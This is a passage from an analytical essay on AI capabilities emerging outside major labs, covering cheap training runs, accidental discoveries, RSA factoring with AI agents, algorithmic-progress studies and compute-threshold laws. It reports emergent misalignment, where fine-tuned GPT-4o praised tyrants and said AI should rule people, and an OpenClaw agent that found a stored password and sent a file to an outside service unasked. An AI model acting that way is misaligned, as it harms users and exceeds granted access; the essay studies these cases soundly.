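One person can now train a general language model for about twice that money. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters that Hugo Vergnes built in his evenings. He trained it on 65 billion tokens in 43 hours on eight rented chips, which is 1.5 × 10²¹ operations by the usual formula. It scored 0.384 on CORE, a collection of language tests, against 0.2565 for OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse. Those fears turned out to be exaggerated,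 but an individual with $1,000 can now train a model that outscores, on CORE, one that a leading laboratory once considered too risky to publish.

Narrower training can shrink a useful model much further. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) examines how small a model can be and still repair real software. Wenhao Chai trained models only on recordings of coding agents at work, without the general text that language models usually start with. On 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, a model with 22.8 million parameters (not counting its vocabulary) solved three, and one with 905 million solved 34. Solving three of 91 tasks is of no practical use, but few people would have guessed that a model that small could solve any. Chai used no larger model as a teacher, though the agents in the recordings presumably ran on much larger ones.

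### One researcher and ten million dollars

All these models were weaker than the best models of their time, except at one narrow task. In the autumn of 2026, two start-ups reported something more ambitious.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published in September by Magic, a company that builds coding agents, compares the company's models with the leading open-weight ones by how well they predict unseen text. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about one-fiftieth of the training compute. The run used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and cost about $500,000. A run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, beat every open base model Magic tested. The saving depends on the text. On mathematics problems, Magic's method was 127 times as efficient as DeepSeek's but only 15 times as efficient as Nvidia's.

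Mirendil-Base, a model for writing code with between 100 and 500 billion parameters, followed in October. Models of this size normally take a team of dozens or hundreds. Mirendil (2026), the company behind it, says that one researcher trained it from scratch in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. The researcher decided what to try and which results to believe. AI agents did the rest, including writing more than 99% of the code, according to the Chinese news report *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026). The project began with an empty code repository and used only public data, with no text generated by other models. In a test of how well models predict code from seven unfamiliar projects, Mirendil-Base came second, behind Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and ahead of models from Nvidia, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

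凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a sceptical essay in Chinese, argued that the achievement had hardly lowered the barrier to training a large model. The argument has considerable merit, because very few lone researchers have a budget of $10 million or colleagues like those at Mirendil. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) reported that the company had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion by June, and it raised another $1 billion in November. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, had helped to lead research teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His co-founder Harsh Mehta had started an effort at Anthropic to automate AI research, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

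The essay is right about money and experience, but the number of people matters too. Anyone on a staff of a hundred might notice something alarming, object to it, or mention it to a friend, as one of Paul Berg's students did in 1971, while a project with one researcher and many agents has only one person who might. Text prediction is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users, so the ranking doesn't show how capable Mirendil-Base is. The company has since trained it further into a product called Fern.

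Mirendil has not published the training compute, but the budget limits how much it could have used. $10 million would buy about 8 × 10²⁴ operations at Heim's rate, or about half that at the price Magic paid. Some of the money paid for the agents and experiments, so the final run was probably smaller than either figure.

### Why DeepSeek is not a small team

For many people, the biggest AI surprise from outside the major labs was R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's best public model, and newspapers reported that it had cost less than $6 million. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

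DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure was real, but it covered only one training run of V3, the model underneath R1. The V3 technical report multiplied 2.788 million hours on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It excluded earlier research and experiments, which are usually most of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent between $25 million and $58 million on computing for research and development, before salaries.

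DeepSeek had a large staff and ample computing power. The reports on V3 and R1 each list around 200 contributors. The company belongs to the founder of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (counting the 37 billion parameters that are active for each token). DeepSeek surprised investors and many American officials because they had not been paying attention to a large, well-equipped laboratory that published its work. That is a different kind of oversight failure from missing a small team's discovery, and it is easier to correct.

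### Surprises in other people's models

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story as the player types. In the summer of 2020, its paying customers, who had no chips of their own, were among the first members of the public to use GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the model with about 3 × 10²³ operations and had reported that it was bad at arithmetic, getting only 29% of two-digit multiplications right.

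In July some players noticed that the model usually failed when they asked for an answer directly, but could often find it if they set up a conversation in which a character in the story explained the working step by step. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains one of the early worked examples. Finding a wording that worked took persistence, and one person in the discussion there admitted, "I almost quit several times."

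Writing out the steps helps because a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. A model that must answer at once has only one token's worth of calculation to produce the start of its answer. If it writes the steps first, each token adds another round of calculation, and the model can use the intermediate results it has already written. A conversation of a thousand tokens took about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which an H100 at full speed could perform in about a third of a second.

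Academic researchers caught up slowly. In January 2022 a team at Google published what became the standard paper on the method, which it called "chain-of-thought prompting". The team's largest model had solved 18% of a set of school mathematics problems, and it solved 57% when the researchers showed it examples with the working written out. *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a note on Andy Matuschak's website, points out that the GPT-3 paper had come out 19 months earlier. Many people had been using a model that was much more capable than its makers had known. The note expresses doubt that anyone can reliably measure what a model can do before releasing it.

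Several groups found the idea separately, and it may have become popular only when models became good enough to benefit from it, so it isn't clear that the players deserve credit for what followed. But they found the effect early, within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, and anyone who read their forums could have known about it a year and a half before the Google paper. They were trying to amuse themselves and see what the model could do, so the discovery was clearly an accident. It was also an important one. OpenAI's o1, the first of the "reasoning models", was released in September 2024 and was trained to work through problems at length before answering.

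OpenAI kept o1's method secret. Within five months, ten researchers, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, had built s1, which imitated part of it. They trained s1 on 1,000 questions in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, using about 10¹⁹ operations. Mauran reported in *Researchers created an AI reasoning model on par with OpenAI's o1* that this cost less than $50.

The headline overstated s1's performance. The model solved 57% of the problems on a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 74% for o1 and 80% for DeepSeek's R1, though it beat o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, which solved 45%. Nearly all of s1's ability came from outside the team. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 350,000 times as many as the team used, and a Google model had written the worked solutions. The team's own training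 was surprisingly small. Training on all 59,000 questions they had collected used more than fifty times as much chip time as training on the best thousand, and the results were hardly any better. Qwen probably already had most of the skill and needed only to learn to use it.

A breakthrough is easier to reproduce once people know it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one man had done it. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. This kind of replication is more of a surprise to the company that made the breakthrough than to the team copying it.

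Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues came across what they called emergent misalignment while studying whether language models can describe habits they have picked up in training. For that study, they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant never mentioned. When they asked the model about unrelated topics, it sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice, or said that AI should rule over people. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

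The team tried to rule out simpler explanations. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the same flawed code did not have this effect. So the code alone was not responsible, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. The effect also appeared, more weakly, in open-weight models. Before publishing in February 2025, the team described the experiment to other AI safety researchers and asked them to predict the result, which most did not foresee.

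This discovery was clearly accidental, but it revealed a behaviour rather than a capability, because the extra training did not enable the model to do anything new. The finding matters because a company might accidentally produce such a model, for example by training on poor data. If the examples averaged 500 tokens each, the extra training on a 32-billion-parameter open model took about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, close to the number used to train AlexNet. OpenAI later found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the damage, but this helps only if someone has noticed it.

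Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had already sold a software business, built OpenClaw without training a model. He wanted to send messages from his phone to an AI agent on his computer, so in November 2025 he connected a chat application to an existing model. He has said the first version took about an hour. The project, renamed twice since then, lets a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another company read a user's messages and files, run programs, and keep working while the user is away.

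Steinberger says that in the early days he absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message, though he had never given it a way to handle sound. It replied anyway, after identifying the file type, converting the file, finding a password for a transcription service on his computer, and sending the recording there. He was delighted, though other people may reasonably find it a little unnerving. The model already had the ability to do this, and Steinberger had given it the access it needed.

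OpenClaw took off in late January 2026, and within days more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The company Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons that strangers had written for OpenClaw and found that 341 were malicious, many of them designed to steal passwords. Steinberger, who joined OpenAI in February, had meant to build an assistant, so OpenClaw was at most partly accidental. He had not planned for so many people with little knowledge of security to give it control of their computers.

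### The factoring records

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. In 1991 the company that sold RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge, and the size of the largest one factored so far is a fair measure of how long a key needs to be. In 2020 six researchers from France and the United States factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits. According to SciTechDaily, this took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

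On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted one of the two factors of RSA-260, and anyone could check it in a moment by dividing. Nobody could tell how he had found it. Lu said he had used pencil and paper, and a colleague suggested it had taken seven months. The next day, in *What’s the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* for *Scientific American*, Hall wrote that Lu had apparently used no AI and guessed that he had tried one prime after another, which could not have worked in the lifetime of the universe.

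Lu published his own account on September 9. As kjfriedo summarizes it in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, he used the best-known existing method and free software that already implemented it. With help from Devin, Cognition's AI programming agent, he rewrote the slow parts to run on graphics chips. The work took about 4,900 chip-days, which he valued at $414,000. It lasted roughly two weeks, with an average of 350 chips running continuously. An earlier factorization had taken six specialists several months, and Emmanuel Thomé, one of the six, expected this one to require about three times as much computing. Lu estimated a roughly tenfold saving on the most laborious stage compared with the best published work.

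Factoring RSA-260 was an engineering gain that involved no new mathematics. Thomé told Hall that it was "certainly feasible", if "not exactly low-hanging fruit". RSA-2048, which websites and banks use, is far harder to factor. *New RSA number factored* explains that the names are confusing because some count decimal digits and others count bits. RSA-260 has 862 bits, compared with 2,048 for RSA-2048.

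Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, which is 34 bits longer than RSA-260. Weis (2026) announced the factors in *RSA-896* and said he had found them with Claude. He works for Anthropic, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, and he used the company's idle chips, up to 2,048 at a time according to technews (2026) in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*. The work may have been one man's side project, but few people have access to that many chips through their employer, so it belongs with the major labs' results, as does the attack on the HAWK signature scheme that Anthropic published in July.

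The run took ten days and about 30 chip-years (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, estimates that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder by the same method, which works out to around a trillion chip-years. On December 1 it still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken. People who never replaced their old 1,024-bit keys have more reason to worry, since Weis considers those keys vulnerable to anyone with a data centre's worth of graphics chips.

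### How many were accidents, and how many were dangerous?

Nine cases remain after excluding the two hobby-sized models, Magic, and the major labs. Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 and emergent misalignment were plainly accidental discoveries. OpenClaw was partly accidental, because its developer did not foresee some of its capabilities or how many people would use it. In the other six cases, people found roughly what they were looking for. AlexNet, for example, astonished outsiders but not Sutskever.

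Two of the nine, deepfakes and OpenClaw, did documented harm. Emergent misalignment and the factoring of RSA-260 are better described as warnings, the first to companies that train models and the second to anyone with an old key. The remaining five harmed nobody directly, though two of them, AlexNet and step-by-step reasoning, contributed to nearly everything that AI can now do, including the harmful things. Counting such indirect contributions would also make the transistor dangerous, and a regulator could do little with a standard that broad.

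Only OpenClaw is on both lists, and only in part. The worst harm came from a man who knew what he was doing, while the most clearly accidental cases hurt nobody. None of the nine had potential consequences close to those of the mousepox virus. These counts come from famous cases, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

The source of these abilities has changed over the years. AlexNet and the first deepfakes did not use anyone else's trained model, and among the seven later cases this is true only of the Tiny Recursive Model. Four of the others began with a model that a large company had trained, and in the remaining two, RSA-260 and Mirendil-Base, AI agents did much of the programming. The last column of the table counts only the operations each team used for training, which is zero in three cases. The estimates assume that H100s ran at 40% of their top speed and older cards at a third.

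| Case | People | Hardware or cost | Upstream model | Team's own training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3 | Two gaming cards, 5 to 6 days | None | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Deepfakes, 2017 | 1 | Home computer | None known | About 3 × 10¹⁷, if one card ran for a day |
| Step-by-step reasoning, 2020 | Players of a game | A game subscription | GPT-3 (3 × 10²³) | None |
| s1, 2025 | 10 | 16 H100s for 26 minutes, under $50 | Qwen2.5-32B (3.5 × 10²⁴) and a Google model | 10¹⁹ |
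| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | 8 | 6,000 training examples | GPT-4o and open-weight models | About 6 × 10¹⁷ for a 32-billion-parameter model |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | 1 | Four H100s for 3 days, about $520 | None | At most 4 × 10²⁰ |
| OpenClaw, 2025 to 2026 | 1 at first | Personal computer | The user's choice of model | None |
| RSA-260, 2026 | 1, with agents | 4,900 chip-days, $414,000 | The model behind the Devin agents | None |
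| Mirendil-Base, 2026 | 1, with agents | Under $10 million | The models behind the agents | At most 8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | About 200 | 2,048 H800s, $5.6 million for the final run | None | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

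## How likely are further AI surprises outside the major labs?

The chance of further surprises depends partly on how much compute it takes to test a new idea. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned about advanced AI, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same AI capability with less compute. His paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 ideas in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Most of these ideas are examples of algorithmic progress.

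For each idea, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and noted how fast the researchers' hardware was. The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations by this count, about six times the figure for the original model alone, because the researchers trained many variants for comparison. The table shows how long some of these experiments would take on the server with eight H100s, again at 40% of its top speed.

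| Idea | Where it came from | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard way to split text into tokens (2015) | University | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Company | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a transformer (2022) | University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 days |
| "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size and amount of text (2022) | Company | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
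| Training models to predict several tokens at once (2024) | Companies | 3.85 × 10²³ | 4 years |

Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 ideas if a government had limited every project to the training compute of GPT-2, the 2019 model that one person can now outdo for about $1,000. They could also have developed about half using no more than eight H100s.

Nine of the ideas, a quarter of the total, took almost no computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers only had to run them briefly and check that the answers stayed the same. But a brief test can still need many chips. Five of the nine are methods for training very large models, and their developers tested them on the equivalent of 16 to 480 H100s.

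Companies found most of the ideas that needed little compute, so such ideas don't necessarily come from people with little money. Barnett credits companies with 29 of the ideas overall and universities with seven. Six of the seven university ideas took less compute than GPT-2, so academics did find useful things with little compute.

The experiments are also getting bigger. Among ideas that took more than a trivial amount of computation, the compute used to develop a new one grew about 2.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so falling prices cannot explain the increase. If the trend continues, a typical idea in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about a thousand H100s. One server would need ten years to do that much computation. At Heim's assumed rate of $1.80 an hour, it would cost about $1.3 million, which is more than most university groups could pay but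 affordable for a well-funded start-up.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea, and later tests of whether it works in larger models, so the true totals were higher, perhaps much higher. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economize, and might have reached the same result with less computing. Barnett also could not count the ideas that companies keep secret, and a simple count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. All 36 were improvements that people were looking for, so they are weak evidence about accidental discoveries. They do show that a small team has the resources to run many of the experiments in which one might happen.

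### Do small finds matter at large scale?

An idea that helps a small model may do little for a large one, and some ideas that look useless in a small model turn out to be important later. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance "compute-independent" if it helps about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" if its main benefits appear only with a lot of compute. They measure the benefit by comparing two methods that reach the same performance:

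**compute-equivalent gain = compute with the old method ÷ compute with the new method**

The best earlier system for translating English into French, for example, took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A transformer did about as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times fewer. In a comparison of two larger systems, the transformer took about 52 times fewer.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent ideas gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones.

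In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern features from a small transformer, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

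Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the transformer a gain of 352. The Chinchilla rule adds a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale, and everything else adds 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two advances that depend on compute account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which Gundlach and colleagues use because the gains multiply. A developer who kept to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold from better methods, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law predicts over ten years.

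The larger numbers are extrapolated from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so a slight error in the slope of either curve would change them a lot. They also fall short of the 22,000 that the study was meant to explain. The experiments do not cover the training behind today's reasoning models. But the basic pattern agrees with what Sanderson and colleagues found, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek's most important innovations also worked best at scale.

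If the pattern holds, a small team could find an important method but see little or no improvement from it. The team might then publish the method as a curiosity or abandon it. A major lab would be the first to learn how powerful the method was, much as the second scientist with the odd rabbits made a discovery that the first had not pursued.

Larger experiments also make ideas like the transformer easier to notice. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, points out that even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so somebody would surely have found the design by now even if everyone had missed it earlier. Forethought concludes that limiting the largest training runs would hold back algorithmic progress more than people had assumed.

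Magic's fiftyfold saving in training compute came in a run half the size of GPT-3's, so large savings are still possible well below the scale of the biggest models. They are harder to achieve with a single server, which would need more than a year and a half to repeat that run.

### Who benefits first?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and any given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could do better than 93%.

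The developers with the most money should usually reach a new level of performance first. If dangerous capabilities require very high performance, they should appear first at the major labs and reach smaller developers later. Governments could then watch a few companies closely and use the delay to prepare. Pilz and colleagues say this would help "at least for a time". But a large developer can end the delay at once by releasing its model's parameters.

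The argument is strongest for capabilities that come from general skill, such as planning a complicated attack. It is weaker for narrow tools. The software that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules ran on an old Mac, and a bigger budget would not have helped much. The lab that first trains a model with a capability also may not be the first to notice it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, but players of a text adventure were among the first to discover that it could reason step by step.

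Researchers disagree about how long the delay lasts. A common estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found that it fell to between a sixteenth and a sixtieth each year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which took an unusually large amount of compute for what they could do, so later developers could match them with much less. The same would not be true of a model that was efficient to begin with.

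How soon a small developer could match a large model depends heavily on which of these rates is right. Eight H100s supply in a month about 1/4,600 of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If the compute needed to match that model falls threefold a year, a month on those eight chips will be enough after 7.7 years. At sixteenfold it takes three years, and at sixtyfold about two. Cheaper chips would shorten all three waits. If the gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, small developers will wait longer than these estimates.

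Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a case that the gap between rich and poor developers will eventually shrink. They start from a scaling law for "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where C is the training compute:

**loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each improvement is smaller than the last. Suppose two hypothetical developers each spend $1,000 on a model. One keeps spending $1,000 on each new model, while the other increases its budget 3.57-fold every year. For both developers, chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and methods become 2.8 times as efficient.

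With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to 0.20 after a little more than three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The richer developer is spending about $336 million by the tenth year and would be spending more than $100 trillion by the twentieth. The second figure is unrealistic, but the result doesn't depend on it, since the gap closes slightly faster if the richer developer's spending levels off.

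The result depends much more on the assumption that both developers benefit equally from better methods, which the later work on scale calls into question. If the poorer developer's methods improved 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the gap after ten years would be about 0.29, more than three times as wide. In real-world data, cheap models have been catching up with the best ones among models that people pay to use, but among models of a fixed size the gap has stayed the same or grown.

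Two models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. Little ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model that is hopeless at it could still predict text nearly as well as one that has mastered it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that their argument may fail for models that learn by trial and error instead of from human text, and for contests such as games, where a slight advantage can decide who wins.

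The size of the gap may not matter for a dangerous capability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when a major lab has a better one. The better model might help with defence, but Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a lasting advantage in biotechnology.

### A new approach that needs little compute

These forecasts all assume that AI will keep developing roughly as it has. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued that a small group could overtake the major labs with a different kind of AI.

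People can start companies, invent sciences and learn unfamiliar jobs without anyone redesigning their brains for each task, so Byrnes argues that some method of learning must make this possible. He attributes this ability mostly to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which repeats roughly the same circuit about 100 million times. The instructions for building the brain and the rest of the body also have to fit into about 25,000 genes. He infers that the method is fairly simple and that nobody has discovered it yet.

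He guesses that a system using this method could match a human mind while running on something like one gaming graphics card. Training it would take less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Eight H100s could do this in two and a half months for about $25,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

Byrnes also expects little warning. Until the method worked well, it would look like one more academic niche. Once it did something impressive, he thinks it might surpass people at nearly everything within about two years, with no more than 30 person-years of work. Knowing the location of every large data centre would help governments only slightly. He does not claim to know when this will happen, but usually says in 5 to 25 years.

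One objection is that somebody would have found such a method already, because AI attracts enormous investment and sudden leaps are rare in fields where success pays so well. Byrnes admits that such leaps are rare, but replies that people overlooked some simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. Few people were trying to improve suitcases, however, whereas neuroscientists and AI researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on learning. Their failure so far suggests that the method is hard to find, though not necessarily complicated.

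Other critics doubt that the brain is simple. It has around 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 H100s. Byrnes thinks a computer could manage with far less, but nobody can check that without knowing how the brain learns. Critics also point out that several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does. This may mean that data and compute matter more than design, or only that these alternatives share the same weakness.

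The disagreement about whether there would be any warning is harder to settle. Byrnes's critics can argue that most technologies are useful before they are powerful, so a promising new kind of AI would attract money, imitators and the attention of the major labs. Byrnes answers that language models became useful early because they could copy human writing. A system that had to work everything out for itself might be useless for years and then improve rapidly, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did once it had learned to play well. He challenges his critics to say what would slow such a system down, but they could fairly ask him why nothing would, since new technologies usually run into unforeseen problems.

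In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes discusses estimates that language models become roughly three or four times as efficient each year. He thinks this steady improvement comes from their dependence on data and compute, so it would not apply to a system modelled on the brain. The work on scale partly supports him, but that also means the record of language models gives no reason to expect the sudden leap he predicts. His case rests mainly on a guess about how the brain works, so one can take the scenario seriously without thinking it likely.

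Byrnes also expected language models to remain useful tools, like search engines, rather than become researchers that might find the new method themselves. That expectation is less plausible now than it was in 2025.

### Do AI research assistants favour small teams?

Mirendil trained a large model with one researcher and a group of AI agents. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one of the skills such a project needs, deciding which experiment to run next. AI models and human experts worked on the same eight research problems. Each participant described experiments in words, and a separate AI programmer carried them out on a single H100, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The programmer was always the same model, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison.

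At least two experts attempted each problem, 24 in all, and models were compared with the best human attempt. If the best expert took 20 hours to reach a certain score and a model took 10, the model earned a 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' score on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

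The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of accelerating, so the recent gains are mostly in speed. The problems also had clear scores and quick feedback, which real research often lacks.

At Heim's rate, 40 hours on an H100 cost $72. A small team that could never hire an expert in every subject can now rent something comparable for this part of the work. The major labs already have experts, so they gain less from each expert they can replace. But they have thousands of times as many chips, and an assistant that doubles the value of every experiment helps them on all of those chips. They can also use their own new models before anyone else. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from fixing training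 systems to running experiments.

None of these tests compares small teams with large ones. Given the costs, it is plausible that assistants let small teams attempt many more projects while the major labs keep their lead in the largest ones.

Models are weaker at choosing problems and inventing methods than at running good experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents work on a training problem without internet access and found that none produced a fundamentally new method. The agents' best results combined techniques similar to those people had already published.

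These results make it seem less likely that a small team could get a breakthrough just by asking an agent for one. They are less reassuring about accidents, which don't require a good idea. Ron Jackson's team was trying to sterilize mice when it accidentally made mousepox more lethal. A team whose agents run a hundred experiments a week is more likely to find something odd than a team that runs two, and its members may understand less of what they see.

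### From a yearly rate to a probability

Suppose surprises happen independently of one another, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of at least one in t years is then:

**1 − e^(−rt)**

If surprises happen at a rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 5% a year, the chance of at least one surprise in five years is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. At 20% a year, it is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

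| Average rate | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (one a century) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% (one in 20 years) | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 20% (one in 5 years) | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| 60% (three in 5 years) | 45% | 95% | More than 99% |

These are illustrations, and the hard part is choosing r. It should be much higher for modest surprises, which cause limited or no harm, than for dangerous ones.

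The best evidence on modest surprises is that they keep happening. The nine AI cases described earlier took place over about fifteen years, or 0.6 a year. Only three were even partly accidental, or 0.2 a year. Famous cases are a poor sample, and they leave out surprises that stayed obscure, so the true rates are probably higher. Three accidents are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, and a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.58 a year could plausibly have produced them. Barnett's cheap experiments and the falling cost of research assistants both suggest that the rate is in the upper part of that range.

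We have much less evidence about dangerous surprises, since none of the nine cases was on the scale of the mousepox virus. If such discoveries happened at a rate of 20% a year, the chance of fifteen years without one would be about 5% (e^(−3)). At 5% a year, the chance would be almost half. Fifteen years without one is therefore decent evidence against the higher rate but almost none against the lower one. This inference also depends on people hearing about any dangerous discovery, and a frightened or secretive team might not have reported one.

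The history of other technologies does not narrow the range much, because the estimated wait for a large jump from a small team runs from two years to two centuries, depending on how many technologies one counts. The argument of Pilz and colleagues supports a low r for dangers that require the most capable models, at least until someone releases such a model openly, but not for dangers from narrow tools. Anyone persuaded by Byrnes has reason to raise r to allow for a new approach, though the amount would depend more on judgment about the brain than on measurement.

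The formula also assumes that r stays the same, but the cost of matching an existing model is falling and research assistants are improving. If the rate changes, the sum of the yearly rates replaces rt. If the rate of dangerous surprises were 1% in the first year and doubled every year, the sum over five years would be 31%, and the chance of at least one surprise would be 27%, compared with 5% at a constant rate of 1%.

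## Which AI rules depend on training compute, and what do they require?

The European Union and California already have laws that depend on training compute, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP and the two states' at 10²⁶. The United States also had a national threshold, set by an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it the first "living example" of a compute threshold. The table includes two proposals that would go much further.

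| Rule | Trigger (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Can officials reach a model below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ | In force | Yes, if it can do a wide range of tasks |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ | In force | Yes, by designating a general-purpose model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | No |
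| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 | Only by changing the numbers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵, or any of six traits | A bill in Congress | Yes, if it has one of the traits |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²² for monitoring, 10²⁴ for a ban | A proposal | Partly, through limits on research |

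### Two thresholds in the European Union

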